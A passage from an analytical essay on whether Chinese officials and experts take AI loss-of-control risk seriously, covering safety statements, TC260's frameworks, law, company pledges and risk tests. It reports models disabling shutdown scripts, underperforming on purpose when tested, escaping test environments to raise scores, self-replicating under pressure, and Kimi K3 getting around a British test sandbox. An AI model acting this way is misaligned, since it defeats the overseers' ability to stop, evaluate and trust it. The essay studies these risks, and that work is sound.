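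Concordia AI does similar work from Beijing, carrying ideas into and out of China. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, handed out its first report on Chinese AI safety at the Bletchley summit and signed the Shanghai statement in 2025. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to Concordia AI, he called for international agreement on red lines. One of its staff helped write the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. In July 2024 it brought Chinese and foreign scientists together at a forum in Shanghai where, by its account, one speaker proposed putting 10% of AI research effort into safety, compared with the third that the Ditchley and Beijing statements had asked for.

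Concordia AI's newsletters and reports are also among the main English sources on this subject, so foreign readers often learn what Chinese experts think about AI risk from an organisation that wants those experts and their foreign colleagues to agree. Its accounts of particular documents are generally careful, and it has pointed out where Chinese texts omit frontier risks. But because its newsletters are about AI safety, they make the topic look like a large part of the Chinese debate.

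### The same few names

The signatory lists for the first four IDAIS statements give a rough indication of whether the same few people sign everything. They contain 43 signatures by 25 people working in mainland China. Yao signed all four statements, and Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang signed three each. These six supplied 19 of the signatures, or 44%. But 14 of the 25 signed only once, and eight of the 15 who signed in Shanghai had not signed before.

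So the circle has grown, but mostly within the same institutions. Fifteen of the 25 come from Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, all of which belong to the association. The organisers also choose whom to invite, and people who dismiss the danger have little reason to come. Another joint statement therefore adds less evidence about Chinese opinion than one would expect from the number of famous names. For example, Zeng's support for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), launched during the UN General Assembly that September, added no new information about his views.

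The sceptic's point is weaker as an argument about influence, because an idea needs only one messenger whom officials trust. Xue, who chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 norms on human control, is a better messenger than many unknown professors would be. The more serious gap is that nobody on the four lists gives an affiliation with the CAC or with TC260, which published the Frameworks, and the first CAICT signatures came ten months after Framework 1.0.

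## Does the wording show official concern, and does it bind anyone?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" with China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). But within days of Amodei's appeal, the standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface, the committee wrote that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its development will outrun human foresight and control (掌控). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

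Analysts explain such language in four ways. It may express real and growing worry among China's technical advisers. It may serve diplomacy, helping China seek leadership in global governance and resist American export controls. "Control" may mean the Communist Party's control, now extended to AI. Or officials may be repeating approved phrases that change little. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they imply different conduct. Worried officials would eventually make companies test for loss of control, even if that was burdensome. Officials who only wanted to impress foreigners could publish the language in good English and require nothing of companies.

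### Worry among the advisers

Sheehan and Singer cautiously lean towards the first explanation, writing of Framework 2.0 that Beijing "may be giving real weight" to safety rhetoric that had been mostly symbolic. Some Chinese commentators went further. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought Framework 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the website of the internet regulator (CAC) that the new aim of keeping technology under human control was a "major leap" in the logic of governance. But both men were explaining a new official document to the public, and people who write such pieces tend to present the document as important.

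The changes between editions are better evidence, because officials who were only repeating a formula would have had no need to keep up with incidents. In September 2025, TC260 presented escape from human control as something that might follow a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. A year later, in Framework 3.0, it cited industry reports to describe things that models had already done. Some had altered or disabled their shutdown scripts and kept working. Others had noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Some had broken out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 lists this behaviour among the risks inherent (内生) in models, near hallucination, and puts full escape from human control in a separate class of secondary (衍生) risks.

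The wording shows concern among the drafters, who are specialists, but it reveals much less about the views of the people above them. There are signs of concern in security circles too. AI Safety in China reports that Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, warned in 2025 of losing control over advanced, self-learning systems, although she sharply criticized the United States in the same interview. It also reports that a scholar at Tongji University argued that existential risk from AI should count as a national security issue.

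Logogram suggests that some scientists may speak about safety largely to present themselves as part of a global class of farsighted experts. Zhang Bo has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because he is chief scientist of a company that sells safeguards for AI. Funding and staffing are better evidence of concern than speeches. Huang Tiejun said in 2025 that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear, but the academy he chairs has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen's Shanghai laboratory, by contrast, supports one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China.

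### Diplomacy and chips

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's forum on Xi's July speech, sees a diplomatic motive. As Chinese models catch up with American ones, she says, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign audiences' concerns, especially in countries where Chinese companies hope to sell. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as an attempt to compete with the United States over global governance and draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, says officials in Washington are not the intended audience, since most countries have no leading AI laboratory and fear being excluded.

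Parts of Framework 3.0 fit this explanation well. TC260 names the Shanghai organisation as an authoritative platform for cooperation. Under supply-chain risks, it complains that "certain countries" (个别国家) use export controls to cut off chips, software and services. This complaint about American trade policy is in the same list of risks as models that refuse to shut down.

Chinese state media also use shared danger as an argument. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes experts for the state newspaper Global Times who say that no winner of an AI race could escape AI's risks. This argument is convenient for Beijing because it implies that the United States gains little safety by holding China back, but it may also be sincere. Beijing's rejection of Amodei's plan is weak evidence that it doesn't care about the danger. Amodei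 wanted to keep the chip controls and preserve the lead of democracies over autocracies, and a government that feared runaway AI as much as he does might still have refused those terms.

The diplomatic explanation fits less well with where the Frameworks were released. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The CAC released it at China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, where China instead presented a plan for spreading the use of AI. The first edition had also led to Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer accept that the official English version and the references to China's Global AI Governance Initiative suggest the document was also meant for foreign readers.

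The third edition followed the same pattern. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of Cybersecurity Week, and the announcement again referred to the Global AI Governance Initiative.

Diplomacy explains the China AI Safety and Development Association much better. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the association deals mainly with foreigners and had no Chinese-language website in October 2025.

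### Whose control?

The third explanation starts from what the authorities have enforced. Sheehan and Singer find that the wish to control politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They describe one of the Party's fears as AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave a different reason for stronger AI security. He said American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Such a model might obey its operators perfectly and still be a threat because they were hostile.

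But a system that nobody can stop is also beyond the Party's control, so the Party has its own reasons to want a working off-switch. A foreign engineer could share that aim while rejecting everything else the Party wants from AI. Training a chatbot to follow censorship rules does little to prevent loss of control, because a chatbot that refuses every forbidden political question might still copy itself to another server.

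Some official texts also give control to people other than officials. Under guidelines that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026, users should keep the final say over what an AI agent decides on its own. Political control explains well which risks regulators dealt with first, but it poorly explains what TC260 means by 失控 ("loss of control") when TC260 describes a model that disables its own shutdown script.

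### What the law requires

By late 2026, the texts that discussed loss of control most fully had the least legal force.

| Text | Force | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (October 2025) | Law, but no new duties for developers | Calls for risk monitoring and assessment in general |
| National Emergency Response Plan (February 2025) | Directs government bodies | Lists AI safety among risks to monitor |
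| Generative AI and labelling rules | Binding on companies | Deal mainly with content, data and labels |
| Rules on ethics review (April 2026) | Binding on universities, institutes and companies | Committees must review projects before work begins |
| Rules on AI companions (July 2026) | Binding on companies | Deal with emotional dependence and children |
| Guidelines on agents (May 2026) | Official guidelines | Name "operational loss of control" |
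| TC260's emergency-response guide (September 2025) | Voluntary | Does not mention it |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Voluntary | Discusses it at length |
| National AI law | No official draft | Appears only in scholars' proposals |

Article 20 is in the law's chapter on support and promotion. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* points out that the article gives later regulations a basis in statute.

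The Emergency Response Plan mentions AI safety alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial irregularities, according to Concordia AI. TC260's more detailed guide for companies covers three categories of incident (harmful content, leaked or corrupted data, and cyberattacks) and grades each incident on four levels of severity. Its example of the most severe level is misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. The guide has no specific category for an agent that copies itself to an outside server, so a company facing such an incident would have to choose the closest of the three.

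The agent guidelines of May 2026 come closest to a rule on loss of control. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. This requirement sets no minimum standard, so a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities, which suggests the term refers to an agent malfunctioning in use rather than a machine competing with humans for power. Still, the guidelines are addressed to developers and show that the term has spread beyond TC260's catalogue.

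China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but did not publish a draft, Legal 500 reports. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader law. The subject was contentious within China. According to Concordia AI, two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that the conditions for a unified law were "not ripe" and that passing one was "not advisable", because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. In October Concordia AI's newsletter was still covering drafts by experts.

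Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has made the proposal that bears most directly on superintelligence. Citing scientists' warnings that misaligned systems could threaten human survival, he proposes a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. According to AI Safety in China, he admits that Chinese lawyers do not agree on the need for a comprehensive law. The law professors' draft that CSET translated has an article on "human intervention" requiring developers to explain safety risks and set up human supervision, but it would not give anyone the suspension power Zhou proposes.

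Regulators could ask companies to test for loss of control without a new law. Ng pointed out in 2024 that companies already send the CAC assessments of their own algorithms, and that officials could ask them to add a test for help with biological weapons, for example. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. They cite the labelling of AI-generated content, where standards took effect within nine months of TC260's draft plan of January 2025.

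That speed also counts against the idea that officials are very worried. Two years after the first Framework, labelling is compulsory but testing for loss of control is not. This may reflect practical difficulty rather than a lack of concern, since a label is easy to specify and there is no agreed test for whether a model might escape control. But in the same January 2025 plan, TC260 had also proposed a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, and Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it.

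### What companies promised and did

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, endorsed the AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments. CAICT then asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share methods of evaluating risk, and mentioned OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as references. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT meant companies to carry out the pledges, although a company that ignores them faces no consequences.

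Companies renewed the commitments in July 2025, adding slightly more on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was not among them. Three Chinese firms had also signed the commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit, which placed more emphasis on defining how much risk is too much. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and that compliance elsewhere was uneven.

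The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had no public plan for controlling a misaligned model and no safeguards in place. It reports the same for the American company Anthropic, though Anthropic had at least promised to make a case for its models' safety once AI could do the work of its junior researchers.

A year later, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company more than a C- for "existential safety", and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades depend largely on public documents, so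 a company that doesn't publish its safety work will score badly. The institute also campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk. Even so, Chinese companies' broken promises can't show that talk about safety is less often backed by action in China than elsewhere.

Chinese AI companies show some signs of effort. Alibaba published an account of its alignment methods and safety testing in 2025. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, Moonshot's curbs on its Kimi model's hacking ability, and DeepSeek's attempts to stop agents from exploiting badly chosen scores. DeepSeek's work serves ordinary customers as well as safety, since they need agents to complete tasks without cheating. Moonshot had a particular reason to take an interest in control, because its Kimi K3 model had got around the restrictions of a British government test environment in August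 2026.

One developer's personal worries suggest why concern about AI may not change what people do. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects that within a year AI will write his kind of specialised code as well as he does. He wrote that if he slowed down or sabotaged the work, other companies would build the same models anyway. He feared a future in which a few companies, Anthropic above all, kept the best AI for themselves, and he wanted it to be open and cheap for everyone.

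### What the tests measure

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the state backs, has done more than most to turn the vocabulary into measurements. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered seven areas:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- strategic deception;
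- uncontrolled AI research by AI systems;
- self-replication;
- collusion between systems.

The laboratory proposed "red lines" for each area, with "yellow lines" as an early warning. It ran some of the tests using software from Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw both the risks and the methods converging with British and American work. A February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, added ways to reduce the risks.

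The laboratory also studied whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. In one scenario demand on the system surged, and in the other its operators were cutting its resources. The researchers separated four steps: recognising that something had to be done, deciding to replicate, making a working copy, and checking that the copy had achieved its purpose. AI Safety in China reports that more than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication. The scenarios were artificial and gave the models a reason to copy themselves, so the result does not show how often a deployed agent would do so.

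CAICT has focused its testing on other risks. In the November 2025 report that gave AGI's escape a medium-to-low priority, it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". When the models were tested on writing code from a description, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

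Concordia AI's monitoring platform compares Chinese and foreign models. Its first report, from 2025, covered models from 15 developers in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform measures how capable a model is and how safely it behaves, and summarises both in a "Risk Index". According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest index reached by any model rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

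These figures track the highest risk score so far, which can never fall. One risky new model can raise it even if every other model has become safer, so the differences between developers are more informative. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four domains. The risk from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, but the report describes no such fall for loss of control. Loss-of-control risk rose most sharply in an American model family, xAI's Grok.

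In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. That August, after launching a second version of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. (A new version may measure differently, so it would be unwise to join the two sets of numbers into one trend.)

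Chinese law may explain part of the stagnation. A Chinese company has to show the CAC that its chatbot refuses forbidden requests, and similar training helps the chatbot refuse to explain how to make a poison. No rule requires the company to check whether an agent resists shutdown. This can't be the whole explanation, because the platform also covers foreign models, whose developers are subject to different laws.

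### Approved phrases and development first

The best textual evidence for the fourth explanation, that officials are following convention, is in Framework 3.0. TC260 kept the heading "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" but rewrote the principle under it. The new text calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to strengthen the line of security, prevent abuse and malicious use, and always keep AI under human control. Xi had used the same list in the same order two months earlier, in the passage of his Shanghai speech that MIRI quotes. The 2025 version of the principle mentioned loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival. In the 2026 version, human survival appears under a different principle, listed with public interests and national security.

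Here the leader's wording replaced the specialists' stronger language. But the drafters also added their own phrase about agents whose behaviour gets out of control (智能体行为失控), so they were not simply copying the leader.

TC260 also put development first. Its opening principle gives development and 安全 ("safety" or "security") equal weight, then calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). CAICT expresses the same idea with a "safety core" inside the "flywheel" of development. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing gives more weight to opportunity than to risk in both words and practice. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia describes AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't put at risk after years of catching up. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the prevailing official view is that AI is powerful but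 governable.

Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that the government had grown more cautious after an earlier wave of policy, that many academic discussions of AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policymaking, and that the CAC was in no hurry to issue binding rules. Three groups of legal scholars had written drafts of an AI law by April 2026, but the government had published none, which supports this view.

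Specialists can also have influence by helping to write standards, which is a much smaller step than the new statute some professors want. In spring 2026 TC260 admitted Concordia AI to WG9, the working group that drafts China's AI safety standards. Concordia AI was already a member that May, when it reported that safety against loss of control was stagnating.
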